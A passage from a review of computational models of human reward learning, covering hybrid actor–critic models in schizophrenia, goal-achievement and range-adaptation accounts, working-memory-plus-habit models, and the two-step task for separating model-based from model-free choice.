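In the test, Q-values have the same influence, 0.3, for a patient with h = 0.6 who forgets half of each Q-value as for a patient with h = 0.3 who forgets nothing. The learning phase can help separate h from d, but Q-learning and actor–critic learning produce very similar choices in that phase. The fitted d was also higher in both groups with schizophrenia. Forgetting could therefore explain some of the apparent failure to use values, and vice versa. Geana and colleagues likewise conclude that both are probably involved and that their task cannot determine how much each contributes.

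In *Value representation in youth psychopathology*, Millman, Gold and colleagues (2026) gave the task over the internet to 708 people aged 12 to 35: 292 at high risk of psychosis, 241 with other psychiatric conditions and 175 healthy controls. The groups did not differ in how often they repeated a choice after a good outcome or switched after a bad one. Within the two clinical groups, people with stronger negative symptoms were slightly less likely to repeat a choice that had won a coin (a correlation of −0.14). This correlation remained after adjusting for depression, which was unrelated to the choices.

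Millman and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model instead of the hybrid, with separate learning rates for favourable and unfavourable outcomes. They attribute the weaker tendency to repeat winning choices to how people update values and how consistently they act on them. Their explanation has no actor or critic, although they studied the same kind of symptom with the same task as the 2012 study.

The transfer test results are hard to explain with their model, however. Healthy participants with a higher inverse temperature preferred the frequent winner more strongly, but in the clinical groups a higher inverse temperature was associated with a preference for the frequent loss-avoider. If the model codes wins as 1, losses as −1 and everything else as 0, and all values start at zero, then the value of a picture from a gain pair can't fall below zero and the value of a picture from a loss pair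 can't rise above it, whatever the learning rates. A higher inverse temperature could then only strengthen the preference for the winner. The clinical result therefore suggests that the model is missing something, and Millman and colleagues recommend comparing it with other models.

### Falling behind on easy choices

In 2018, Hernaus and colleagues tested the idea behind the hybrid differently, with 42 patients and 36 controls. They used the task with rich and poor blocks described earlier, which had no losses and ended with a 112-trial transfer test of all the options.

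Hernaus and colleagues predicted that patients would fall furthest behind on the easiest choices. A Q-learner stores the reward rate of each option, so its preference grows steadily as the rates move apart. An actor's response weights mostly reflect which option in a pair did better than expected, so they show less about how far apart the options are in value. A person who relies more on the actor should therefore gain less from a large difference in value. They said a general difficulty with learning would usually do more harm on hard choices.

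The transfer test results matched this prediction. Accuracy rose with the difference in reward rate in both groups, but less steeply in patients (p = 0.02, or 0.01 for new pairings alone). Group differences at particular levels of difficulty were of borderline significance (p = 0.04 to 0.06).

The table gives the average fitted values of the model's six parameters.

| Parameter | Controls | Patients |
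|---|---|---|
| Critic's learning rate | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Actor's learning rate | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Q-learning rate | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Mixing weight (1 is pure Q-learning) | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Share of random choices | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Only the mixing weight and the share of random choices differed significantly between patients and controls. By the model's measure, both groups relied more on Q-learning than on the actor–critic, but patients did so to a lesser degree. The individual weights overlap considerably, with standard deviations of 0.25 in controls and 0.33 in patients. If the weights were normally distributed, a randomly chosen control would have a higher weight than a randomly chosen patient only about two-thirds of the time.

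The difference in random choices could also explain the pattern across easy and hard choices. If nobody chose at random, suppose everyone would be right 98 per cent of the time on an easy pairing and 60 per cent on a hard one. With the controls' 9 per cent random choices, these figures fall to 94 and 59 per cent. With the patients' 27 per cent, they fall to 85 and 57 per cent. The patients would then score 9 percentage points below controls on the easy pairing but only 2 points below on the hard one, even though both groups had learned equally well.

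Hernaus and colleagues acknowledge that random choices contributed. But the improvement in a person's accuracy on easier pairings correlated more strongly with the mixing weight than with the share of random choices (absolute rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.38). Since the fit used only the learning phase, this is good evidence that the weight measures something about a person's behaviour. The correlation is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a person who learns poorly for another reason could have both a low weight and a flat accuracy curve.

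The other prediction, derived earlier, was that an actor–critic learner whose critic tracks the reward rate of a whole block would prefer a 75 per cent option from the poor block to a 75 per cent option from the rich block. Patients showed this preference (p = 0.04) and controls showed none (p = 0.99). But the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.21), so the experiment does not show that patients have a stronger context bias than healthy people. Each participant faced this pairing only four times. The critic's learning rate, weighted by the person's reliance on the actor–critic, also did not predict the strength of a patient's bias (correlation of magnitude 0.13, p = 0.41).

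Hernaus and colleagues acknowledge that the mixing weight did not track the severity of symptoms, although the main finding in 2012 was a link with negative symptoms. They suggest that their wider range of pairings may have revealed a deficit in patients generally. They also acknowledge that model-based learning, in which a person works out values from knowledge of what leads to what, predicts the same choices as Q-learning in this task. The patients may therefore have relied less on explicit reasoning about the task, with no change in how they store values.

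### How often and how much

In a follow-up with 49 patients and 38 controls, Hernaus and some of the same colleagues varied the size of rewards as well as their probability. Neuroscience News' *Inability to Integrate Reward Information Contributes to Undervalued Rewards in Schizophrenia* reproduces the abstract of the study, which appeared in December 2018. Options gave 0, 1, 2 or 3 points with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, and participants had to choose the one with the highest value, calculated as reward size multiplied by probability.

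For example, an option that gives 3 points 80 per cent of the time is worth 2.4 points on average, and one that gives 1 point 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.9. A person who notices only how often each option gives a reward would choose the one worth 0.9. Patients with severe motivational deficits made similar mistakes, giving too little weight to the size of rewards. They again fell further behind as the difference in value between the options increased. They also had lower mixing weights, which this time correlated with the severity of their motivational symptoms.

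In simulations, the actor's response weights depended more on how often an option was rewarded than on how large the rewards were. This may be partly due to how the model scales the weights. Geana and colleagues state that the 2012 model rescaled the actor's weights on every trial, as their own does. This prevents larger rewards from increasing the weights overall. If the follow-up used the same version, its actor was bound to represent reward size poorly. Without rescaling, larger rewards would produce larger weights, at least while the critic was still learning.

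The relation between mixing weights and symptoms is therefore inconsistent. It appeared in 2012 and in the study of reward size but not in the 2018 study of rich and poor contexts. In the much larger sample of Geana and colleagues, the correlation with loss of motivation and pleasure was −0.13 across all patients (p = 0.06) and −0.10 among those with schizophrenia (p = 0.21). The 2021 review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* notes that the link between loss of motivation and problems processing rewards has not always been clear, and that cognitive difficulties or self-defeating beliefs may play a part.

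### Two explanations without a critic

The studies so far compared the hybrid mainly with its two components. Molinaro and Collins added two models in which a person stores a value for each option, as in Q-learning, but the reward used in the delta rule depends on the alternatives.

One of them is range adaptation, the rescaling model mentioned earlier. Its formula uses the best and worst outcomes in each context:

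r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

An avoided loss becomes (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, the same as a win. One reason to expect this kind of rescaling is that neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so a brain can distinguish outcomes more precisely if it represents them in relative terms.

The other is the model that Molinaro and Collins call intrinsically enhanced. It assumes that people find it rewarding to reach a goal, and that their goal in these tasks is to get the best outcome available. The reward that they learn from is

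r* = ωg + (1 − ω)r

Here g is 1 if the outcome was the best available and 0 otherwise. The goal weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much reaching the goal counts relative to the coins or points. A person with ω = 0.46 experiences a win as 0.46 + 0.54 = 1, an avoided loss as 0.46 + 0 = 0.46, and a loss as 0 − 0.54 = −0.54.

In the gain and loss task, the goal-achievement model reduces to ordinary Q-learning when ω = 0 and to range adaptation when ω = 1. The table shows the values that each of the three models would store for the 90 per cent pairs after long training. The middle column uses ω = 0.46, the average goal weight fitted to the 2012 data.

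| Option | Q-learning (ω = 0) | Goal achievement (ω = 0.46) | Range adaptation (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent winner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Infrequent winner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frequent loss-avoider | −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Frequent loser | −0.9 | −0.44 | 0.1 |

The middle column matches the results of Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues, who found in every group that people preferred the frequent winner to the loss-avoider, and the loss-avoider to the infrequent winner. Q-learning predicts only the first preference, and range adaptation predicts only the second. The goal-achievement model predicts both for any goal weight strictly between 0.2 and 1.

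Molinaro and Collins fitted these models, along with the hybrid, ordinary Q-learning and win-stay-lose-shift, to three published datasets. These were the 2012 data and two experiments by Bavard and colleagues in which outcome sizes varied between pairs. The table gives each model's responsibility, which is the average probability that it generated a participant's choices.

| Dataset | People | Goal achievement | Range adaptation | Hybrid |
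|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, gains and losses | 75 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Bavard and colleagues (2018), small and large gains and losses | 60 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Bavard and colleagues (2021), small and large gains | 800 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The hybrid thus described almost nobody in the data for which Gold and colleagues had developed it. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the five responsibilities printed for this dataset add up to 0.90 instead of 1. The goal-achievement model's lead over range adaptation is also modest there, with a protected exceedance probability of 0.84. A responsibility of zero means that another candidate did better for almost everyone, which can happen even if the hybrid's predictions were only slightly worse.

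In the dataset of 800, participants learned some pairs of options that gave 10 points or nothing and others that gave 1 point or nothing. The better option in each pair gave points 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. The transfer test then offered the worse option from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, against the better option from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants chose the more valuable option only 42 per cent of the time.

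The fitted goal weights in this dataset were higher when people also saw the outcome of the option they rejected (0.60 against 0.53) and when they learned the pairs in separate blocks (0.59 against 0.52). Both conditions make it easier to recognise the best available outcome. This fits the goal-achievement account and explains how conditions that help people learn can lead to worse choices afterwards.

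### A test of the middle option

Range adaptation and goal achievement make similar predictions in most of these tasks, so Molinaro and Collins designed one in which the predictions differ. Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the low symbol gave about 14 points, the middle one about 50 and the high one about 86. Participants saw the outcomes of all available symbols after every choice.

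The two middle symbols differed only in which symbol they were paired with. Each full set appeared 20 times, and the low and high symbols of each set appeared together as a pair another 20 times. The first middle symbol also appeared 20 times with the low symbol of its set, and the second appeared 20 times with the high symbol of its set. The first was therefore the best available option on 20 of its 40 appearances, while the second was never the best option available.

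If people treat each set of three as one context, range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. The goal-achievement model gives the first a higher value. With a goal weight of 0.46, which was also the average in this experiment, and points divided by 100, the first symbol's value settles at 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.50 and the second's at 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27. These figures assume that people learn equally from every appearance of a symbol.

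When the two middle symbols appeared together in the transfer test, participants chose the first one 76 per cent of the time. On average, they rated it as worth 56 points and the other as worth 39, although both had given 50. The goal-achievement model had a responsibility of 0.83, compared with 0.08 for win-stay-lose-shift and 0.09 for range adaptation, even though range adaptation had an extra parameter that could raise or lower the value of middle outcomes.

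Range adaptation would predict the same preference if people treated each pair as a separate context, because the first middle symbol would then be the best of its pair and the second the worst. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a control study with another 50 people, in which the unavailable symbol and its outcome stayed on the screen. The preference remained, and it also appeared in a direct replication with 55 people. The control result makes it less likely that people treated the pairs as separate contexts but does not rule this out, since they could have attended only to the symbols they could choose.

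The experiment is good evidence against simple range adaptation, but it doesn't test the goal-achievement model against the hybrid, which Molinaro and Collins left out of this comparison. An actor–critic learner would often choose the first middle symbol when it appeared with the low one, and would strengthen that response while its critic was still learning. It would seldom choose the second middle symbol, which always appeared with a better one. If it carried these response weights into the transfer test, it too would prefer the first. A tendency to repeat past choices would have the same effect, because anyone who learns the task chooses the first middle symbol far more often than the second.

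The ratings help here because participants gave them separately from their choices. A hybrid learner that based its ratings on its Q-values should rate both symbols near 50, and perseveration in choice would not directly change those ratings. The 17-point gap therefore favours a model in which the competition changes the stored value. But people may also infer what a symbol is worth from how often they remember choosing it.

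Molinaro and Collins acknowledge several simplifications. Their models assume that people know the best and worst possible outcomes from the start, and that a goal is either reached or missed. Participants may also have other goals, such as finishing quickly. Range adaptation and goal achievement could operate together, and a model that stores the rank of each outcome among its alternatives might explain some of the same choices.

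### What a lower mixing weight could mean

The low mixing weights in patients could also be interpreted using the goal-achievement model. In the gain and loss task, this model and the hybrid can produce almost the same transfer choices, with h in the goal-achievement model taking the role of 1 − ω in the hybrid.

Suppose learning has finished, the critic settled early, and the actor's response weights differ by 0.8 within each pair, as the Q-values do. The table shows the resulting differences in the quantities that enter the softmax.

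| Comparison | Hybrid | Goal achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Better option minus worse option, same pair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Frequent winner minus frequent loss-avoider | h | 1 − ω |
| Infrequent winner minus frequent loss-avoider | h − 0.8 | 0.2 − ω |

If h = 1 − ω, the two columns are identical. Both models preserve the differences within a pair and reduce the distance between gain pairs and loss pairs. The distance shrinks in the hybrid because the actor does not encode the level of each pair, and in the goal-achievement model because avoiding a loss adds a bonus of ω. A patient with h = 0.48 and a patient with ω = 0.52 would therefore make the same choices in the transfer test.

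Real learners do not match these assumptions exactly, and the models also differ in how they learn from trial to trial. These differences presumably allowed Molinaro and Collins to distinguish the models on the 2012 data. But a lower fitted h in patients could easily result from a higher ω. Such patients would store a value for every option and choose by those values, but they would care more than other people about getting the best outcome on offer and less about the money. Because Molinaro and Collins pooled patients and controls, their results do not show whether ω differs between the groups.

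A higher goal weight, ω, could also produce the insensitivity to reward size. One option pays 3 points 80 per cent of the time, and another pays 1 point 90 per cent of the time. Dividing the points by 3 makes the largest reward 1. If a win is the best available outcome for both options, their values are then 0.8 and 0.3 + 0.6ω. The difference is 0.5 for a person who cares only about points (ω = 0), but 0.2 for a person with ω = 0.5. Above ω = 0.83, the person prefers the option that pays less but more often.

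The lower fitted weight has held up best of the original conclusions. It has appeared in every study that fitted the hybrid to patients, including unmedicated patients. Geana and colleagues also found that a classifier using only the mixing weight and the share of random choices distinguished medicated patients from controls slightly better than the best classifier based on accuracy (scores of 0.78 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect). However, Gold is an author of all these studies, and the independent study by Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues did not fit the hybrid.

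The behavioural difference is less consistent. Patients usually learn less accurately than controls, but this could result from general cognitive difficulties. The more specific finding, a weaker preference for winning over avoiding losses, was clear in 2012, absent in 2017 and limited to unmedicated patients in 2022. The fitted weight may be more consistent because it combines information from many choices, or because it reflects other differences, such as forgetting.

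The proposed mechanism, in which an intact actor–critic takes over when expected values fail, has the least support. The 2026 review *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the problem more broadly as difficulty forming, maintaining and using representations of value, with several possible causes. Colas and colleagues used brain imaging to separate a critic's prediction errors from those of a Q-learner.

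In the 2018 task with rich and poor blocks, every outcome was either a coin or nothing. If a coin counts as the best available outcome, range adaptation and goal achievement both reduce to ordinary Q-learning in this task and predict no preference between the two 75 per cent options. An actor–critic that tracks the block's reward rate does predict a preference. The weak context bias that Hernaus and colleagues found in patients is therefore more informative about the mechanism than their stronger result on easy choices, but it is based on four direct comparisons per person. A study with many more of these comparisons, and with the goal-achievement model among the candidates, would test the actor–critic explanation much more directly than existing choice data do.

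## Working memory and habit mistaken for reward learning

The models fitted to the gain and loss experiments assume that people build up their preferences gradually from prediction errors. But someone who has just pressed the right button may remember which one it was. In a delta-rule fit, such memory looks like a learning rate near 1, because a value that moves all the way to the latest reward is a record of that reward. Researchers who leave memory out of their models can therefore mistake it for fast reward learning.

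### Two to six associations at once

*How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?* (Collins and Frank, 2012) introduced a task that separates working memory from reinforcement learning. Participants see pictures one at a time, press one of three keys and learn whether the key was correct. Each picture has one correct key, which stays the same for the whole block, and the feedback is always truthful. Two pictures can share a key, so knowing the correct key for one picture doesn't help with another. The number of pictures in a block, called the set size, usually varies from two to six, and each picture appears 10 to 15 times in a mixed order.

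A delta-rule learner keeps separate values for each picture and updates them only when that picture appears. After five presentations of a cat, it should choose the correct key for the cat equally often whether the block contains one other animal or five. Working memory, the short-term store people use to keep a phone number in mind, should do worse with more pictures because it holds only a few items and loses them over time. In the usual version of the task, a picture returns after an average of two trials in a set of two and six trials in a set of six.

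People are nearly perfect after a few presentations in small sets and improve gradually in large ones. Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017), in *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, note that a delta rule without working memory can reproduce the basic learning curves if its learning rate falls as set size grows, but that this does not explain why the rates should differ. The model also misses finer effects, such as long gaps between presentations mattering less once people have had more practice.

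### A mixture of memory and reward learning

Collins and Frank combined a value learner with a working memory. The equations here are from the variant that Collins, Ciullo and colleagues fitted to 26 people. The slow learner applies the delta rule to a value Q(s, a) for each picture s and key a. Memory stores the latest outcome in a single step, which is the same rule with a learning rate of 1:

W(s, a) ← r

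Both start at 1/3, since one key in three is correct. On every trial, the contents of memory also fade towards that starting point:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + φ[1/3 − W(s, a)]

The slow learner can forget too, but less quickly. Each process turns its numbers into a policy with the softmax, and the model mixes the two policies, with a weight of w on memory and 1 − w on the slow learner. At the start of a block, the weight on memory is

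w = ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the set size, K is the number of pictures the person can hold in memory, and ρ is the person's general reliance on memory. Someone with K = 3 and ρ = 0.9 gives memory a weight of 0.9 in sets of two or three, but only 0.45 in a set of six.

Suppose this person gets a new picture right on the first try, and the picture comes back immediately. With an inverse temperature of 25, memory is almost certain to choose the same key again. A slow learner with α = 0.05 has raised that key's value only from 0.33 to 0.37, so it chooses the key with probability 0.53. The mixture of the two chooses it with probability 0.95 in a set of two pictures and 0.74 in a set of six.

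In the 2017 version, the weight also changes after each correct response, according to how well each process would have predicted it:

w ← wp_W / [wp_W + (1 − w)p_Q]

Here p_W and p_Q are the probabilities of the correct key under memory and under the slow learner, with p_W allowing for the chance that memory never stored the picture. If practice has raised the slow learner's probability to 0.9 and memory's is 0.6, the weight on memory falls from 0.45 to 0.35, so control passes gradually from memory to the slow learner.

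The design identifies a component that does not depend on set size. Calling that component reward learning is a further assumption, because a slow process with no capacity limit need not store values.

### Which mistakes people repeat

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested this assumption on seven datasets with 594 people in all.

| Dataset | People | Details |
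|---|---|---|
| Collins and Frank | 79 | Sets of two to six, 18 blocks |
| Schizophrenia study | 85 | 49 patients and 36 controls, slower trials |
| EEG study | 40 | 22 blocks during scalp recordings |
| Brain-imaging study | 26 | 18 blocks in a scanner |
| Development study | 300 | Ages 8 to 30, at most five pictures per block |
| New study | 30 | Half the blocks gained points, half avoided losses |
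| Probabilistic version | 34 | Sets of three or six, feedback sometimes misleading |

Each picture has two wrong keys. For each error in the six datasets with truthful feedback, Collins counted how often the participant had already pressed that wrong key for that picture, and how often they had pressed the other wrong key. A person who learns from negative feedback should mostly choose the wrong key they have pressed less often.

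For example, suppose the second key is correct for a triangle, and a participant has wrongly pressed the first key twice and the third key once. The table shows what three slow processes would do if they made another error. The calculations use a learning rate of 0.1, an inverse temperature of 25 and starting values of 1/3.

| Slow process | Strength of key 1 | Strength of key 3 | Chance that the next error is key 1 |
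|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | 0.27 | 0.30 | 32% |
| Value learner that ignores errors | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Process that strengthens every chosen key | 0.46 | 0.40 | 82% |

In small sets, people clearly avoided their earlier mistakes. This avoidance weakened as the sets grew, and in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, it was no longer detectable at that size. In the schizophrenia and development studies the pattern reversed, and late in learning, people working on large sets tended to repeat whichever error they had made more often before.

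In large sets, people learned the correct keys but failed to learn which of the wrong keys to avoid. More random responding does not explain this well, because enough randomness to hide any avoidance would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

Collins fitted many mixtures of working memory and reward learning and simulated the main ones. The simulated models reproduced the learning curves, but all of them predicted that people would still clearly avoid past errors in sets of six, even when the slow learner ignored errors completely. Such a learner favours neither of the two wrong keys, but memory still contributes to some choices in a large set and steers them away from past errors. For the avoidance to disappear, the slow learner has to favour repeating past errors.

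Collins also considered several less direct explanations. One version of the model gave people a fixed preference for certain keys, which could make them repeat an error regardless of feedback. Others let the value learner forget, or removed memory entirely when the set exceeded its capacity. Another added a tendency to favour keys that work for many pictures, a form of policy compression. *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* makes a related proposal that the effect of set size comes from bounded rationality instead of memory decay. None of Collins's changes improved the fit or reproduced the errors.

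### A process that strengthens whatever was chosen

The best model kept the working memory and replaced the value learner with a process that Collins compares to a habit. Its association strength H changes according to

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H[r′ − H(s, a)]

The subjective outcome r′ is 1 after a correct response and r₀ after an incorrect one. With r₀ = 0, the update is the ordinary delta rule. With r₀ = 1, an error strengthens the chosen key just as a correct response does, and H records how often the person has pressed that key for that picture. H then resembles the choice trace used to model perseveration, but is specific to each picture. The models also include a separate tendency to repeat the previous trial's key press, whatever the picture.

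The version with r₀ fixed at 1 had the best AIC in all six datasets with truthful feedback. It also reproduced the pattern of errors and how that pattern changed during learning. In a related model that left r₀ free, its estimated value was high for most people, so the result does not depend on fixing it in advance. In tests on simulated data, the fitting procedure could distinguish the main candidate models.

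The winning model can still use feedback, because a fitted parameter, shared with memory, can shrink the learning step after an error. Suppose α_H is 0.1 and the step is half as large after errors. A correct response then raises the strength from 1/3 to 0.40, and an incorrect one raises it from 1/3 to 0.37. Errors still strengthen the response, though less than successes do, which is why the model can explain their repetition. If the step after errors shrank to zero, the process would be identical to the error-ignoring value learner, which had already failed. The habit interpretation therefore depends on the size of the step after errors, and it is clearest when the step is the same after both outcomes.

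The new dataset is also relevant to the gain and loss experiments. In half of its blocks people gained 1 point or nothing, and in the other half they lost 1 point or nothing. People behaved the same in both, and letting any parameter of the winning model differ between them did not improve the fit. But the experiment had no transfer test that paired responses from gain blocks with responses from loss blocks, so it cannot show whether people had stored the difference in outcome level between the two.

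The probabilistic version addresses the objection that truthful feedback gives people no reason to average over trials. The correct key earned positive feedback 92 per cent of the time in some blocks and 77 per cent in others, and a wrong key earned negative feedback at the same rates. The best model again had a slow process that treated both positive and negative feedback as successes.

Its fast process is harder to classify. Collins allowed the learning rate of working memory to fall below 1 so that the model could retain a hypothesis about the best key despite a misleading outcome. This makes working memory a delta-rule learner that forgets and contributes more in small sets. Collins does not count it as reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the usual theory has no capacity limit. Someone who defines reinforcement learning by the delta rule alone could say that people learn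 values in this task, but only a few at a time, and soon forget them.

### How a habit comes to imitate a value learner

Collins used a simulation to show how a process that strengthens every choice can acquire a sensible policy if another process guides some of the choices. On its own, such a process might keep repeating its first response, whether or not that response was any good.

The simulated task has two slot machines. A pays with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The agent makes 20 or 50 choices using an equal or unequal mixture of memory and habit. Memory holds only the last payoff from each machine. The habit process adds a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 to the strength of whichever machine the agent plays:

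H ← H + 0.1(1 − H)

Without memory, the habit process chose A half the time on average at every value of p. Individual agents can still develop preferences. If both strengths start at zero and the agent plays A first, A's strength rises to 0.1, and with an inverse temperature of 5, the probability of choosing A on the next trial is 0.62. But an agent is equally likely to play B first, and the payoffs don't affect either preference.

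Suppose memory and habit have equal weight and p = 0.8. Memory strongly favours A when A last paid a coin and B last paid nothing, which is usually the case, and favours neither when their last payoffs were equal. On average, memory alone would lead the agent to pick A about 80 per cent of the time. Habit starts with no preference, so the agent at first picks A about 65 per cent of the time. Because it plays A more often than B, A's habit strength grows faster.

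In a calculation that follows only the average number of choices, the habit process by itself would choose A with a probability of about 0.80 after 10 trials, about 0.90 after 20 and about 0.86 after 50. A value learner in the same mixture would reach about 0.97, so the habit process imitates it imperfectly, but both prefer the better machine. Both also respond to p. When the machines pay equally often, memory favours neither on average, so the habit process has no preference to copy.

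The habit process has come to favour the better machine without receiving any information about reward. Memory of past rewards changed the agent's choices, and the habit process recorded those choices.

In this version of the rule, an unplayed machine's strength does not fade, and the agent still plays B occasionally, so B's strength eventually approaches 1 too. By 200 trials the two strengths would be nearly equal, and the habit's preference for A would almost have disappeared. A long enough session could therefore expose this particular habit process. If the strengths of unplayed machines faded, the preference would last, and a longer session would help less.

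### Why two options hide the difference

With only two options, there is only one wrong choice, so the error analysis is impossible because there are no different mistakes to compare. The agent increasingly chooses the option that has given more reward, but either value learning or a habit guided by memory could produce this behaviour.

After a single loss, value learning makes the agent less likely to repeat the choice, while habit makes it more likely to. But the observer sees the combined effect of habit and working memory, where memory makes the agent respond to the loss and habit makes it repeat earlier choices. A value learner that learns less from losses than from wins can behave similarly, for the same reason that perseveration can look like unequal learning rates.

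A third option matters because people who learn the correct response can still differ in how they distribute their errors between the other two. The learning curve mostly reflects how well people learn the correct response, so mixtures with a value learner could match the curve while getting the errors wrong. Collins suggests that future experiments should deliberately separate what people have chosen from what has rewarded them. Forced choices are one possible way, since they can give a person many rewards from an option they rarely choose freely.

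### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, had already proposed that habits need no record of reward. Computational researchers had usually equated habits with model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal chooses actions using stored estimates of future reward. In an older view, a situation can trigger a habitual action directly, without the animal evaluating its consequences. Miller and colleagues modelled this older view with a habit system that strengthens recently taken actions.

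Their model explains two standard signs of habit. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing after the experimenter has made the food unattractive (insensitivity to devaluation), or after the food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses (insensitivity to contingency degradation). Neither change directly affects a system that only counts past presses. The model also accounts for how different reward schedules affect the speed of habit formation, and treats perseveration in repeated-choice tasks as another sign of the habit system.

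Continued pressing after devaluation does not by itself favour this account over stored values, because a model-free learner also keeps pressing at first. Its stored value stays high until it experiences the devalued food as the result of a press. The two accounts differ more clearly over how habits begin. In a chapter on the same idea, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that on some older and more recent views, repetition creates habits even without reinforcement, whereas a value learner would need some reward.

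This proposal is more radical than the "value-free" policy-gradient methods discussed earlier, in which reward still determines how much each action is strengthened. In the pure habit rule, reward affects learning only by influencing which actions the agent takes. Collins extends the idea to tasks where the right action depends on the picture, with working memory guiding the habit. The repeated errors are direct behavioural evidence for such a habit process, and this evidence is harder to get from perseveration in a two-option task.

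### Could a value learner still be there?

Collins also fitted a model that combined memory, habit and a value learner. After AIC's penalty for extra parameters, it fitted worse than the model with only memory and habit, but it did reproduce the errors. The data therefore don't rule out a value learner with a small influence on these choices. Collins accepts that such a learner may be easier to detect in other experiments, and that an untested form of reward learning might also explain the errors.

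The evidence is strongest against the claim that working memory and an ordinary value learner together explain everything. It is weaker evidence that people have no slow value learning, because a model can fit the data without a process that the task barely requires. In this task, working memory is almost enough on its own to solve the easy blocks.

Collins considers it unlikely that truthful feedback makes people switch off reward learning, because most researchers think that such learning is automatic and because the probabilistic version gave the same result. That version had only 34 participants, and its evidence came more from model comparison than from the distinctive errors. Collins also cites similar conclusions from other human learning tasks, but it is still unclear whether the result extends to most of the tasks that researchers model with reinforcement learning.

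A delayed test gives further evidence about the slow process. In *The Tortoise and the Hare* (Collins, 2018), 85 people learned which key to press for each picture in sets of three or six. After an unrelated task lasting about 11 minutes, they took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback. Working memory could not have held so many associations for so long. People remembered the keys from the large sets better, even though they had learned the small sets more accurately.

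Neither slow process predicts this if it learns independently of memory. People made more correct choices and received more rewards in the small sets, which should have built stronger habits and higher values for the correct keys. The 2018 explanation is that the value learner's prediction errors take memory's expectations into account, so when memory already predicts the reward, the error is small and the value learner learns little. The habit process in the 2025 model has no comparable link to memory and would need one to explain the delayed test, which is a good reason to keep value learning among the candidates.

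Results on punishment fit either a reinforcement learner or a habit process working alongside working memory. In *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Interact When Avoiding Punishment and Pursuing Reward Concurrently*, Hitchcock, Kim and Frank (2025) analysed 275 people who learned to gain rewards and avoid punishments at the same time. People avoided punishment during learning but later retained little of what they had learned about it. In the paper's model, working memory produces the avoidance, and the slow component is a reinforcement learner that retains little about punishment. A habit process would also retain little about punishment. To separate the two accounts, one would have to test whether people are indifferent between actions that led to punishment or prefer the one they took more often.

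In 2026, Bera and colleagues still modelled the slow component as reinforcement learning when comparing people with and without schizophrenia. Ging-Jehli, Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues (2026) also used a model that combines working memory and reinforcement learning to study 255 people with depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or no diagnosis. They report that people with schizophrenia use negative feedback less. A stronger tendency to repeat earlier errors could produce the same finding if the model has no habit process.

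Whether the slow component is labelled reward learning or habit also affects how drug studies are interpreted. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people methylphenidate, a stimulant, and sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. In their fits, methylphenidate raised the slow learning rate, while sulpiride made working memory contribute less and fade faster. If the slow component is a habit rather than reward learning, the first result means that methylphenidate made people's choices turn into habits faster, though the choices might look much the same in either case.

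## Separating planning from stored values in the two-step task

All the learners described so far choose using something they have stored about each action, such as a value, a response weight or a count of past choices. People can also work out where an action will lead. For example, a driver whose usual road is closed can plan a route they have never driven. Choosing by planning is called model-based, and choosing by stored values or response strengths is called model-free. An ordinary bandit task cannot separate the two, because each action leads directly to its reward and there is nothing to plan.

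### A reward in the wrong place

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave 17 people a task with two choices on each of 201 trials. Participants first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to a pink pair of options 70 per cent of the time and to a blue pair 30 per cent of the time, and B did the reverse. Participants then picked an option from the pair and got a coin or nothing. Each option's chance of paying drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants had to keep learning. They knew that each character led mainly to one pair and that this would not change, but they had to find out which pair.

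The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant picks A, lands in blue and wins. A model-free agent raises the stored value of A, because A came before the reward, and becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based agent raises the value of the blue option. The best way to get back to blue is B, so the agent becomes more likely to switch. It computes

Q_MB(A) = 0.7V(pink) + 0.3V(blue)

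Q_MB(B) = 0.3V(pink) + 0.7V(blue)

where V is the value of the better option in each pair. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each pair has only one option, all values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5. The win raises V(blue) to 0.75, which makes A worth 0.575 and B worth 0.675. The table shows the probability of repeating A after each kind of trial.

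| Last trial | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The model-free agent responds to the reward and ignores the transition. For the model-based agent, a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward, so its choices show an interaction between reward and transition. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants as a group. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a clearly positive reward effect, 10 showed a clearly positive interaction, and 7 showed both.

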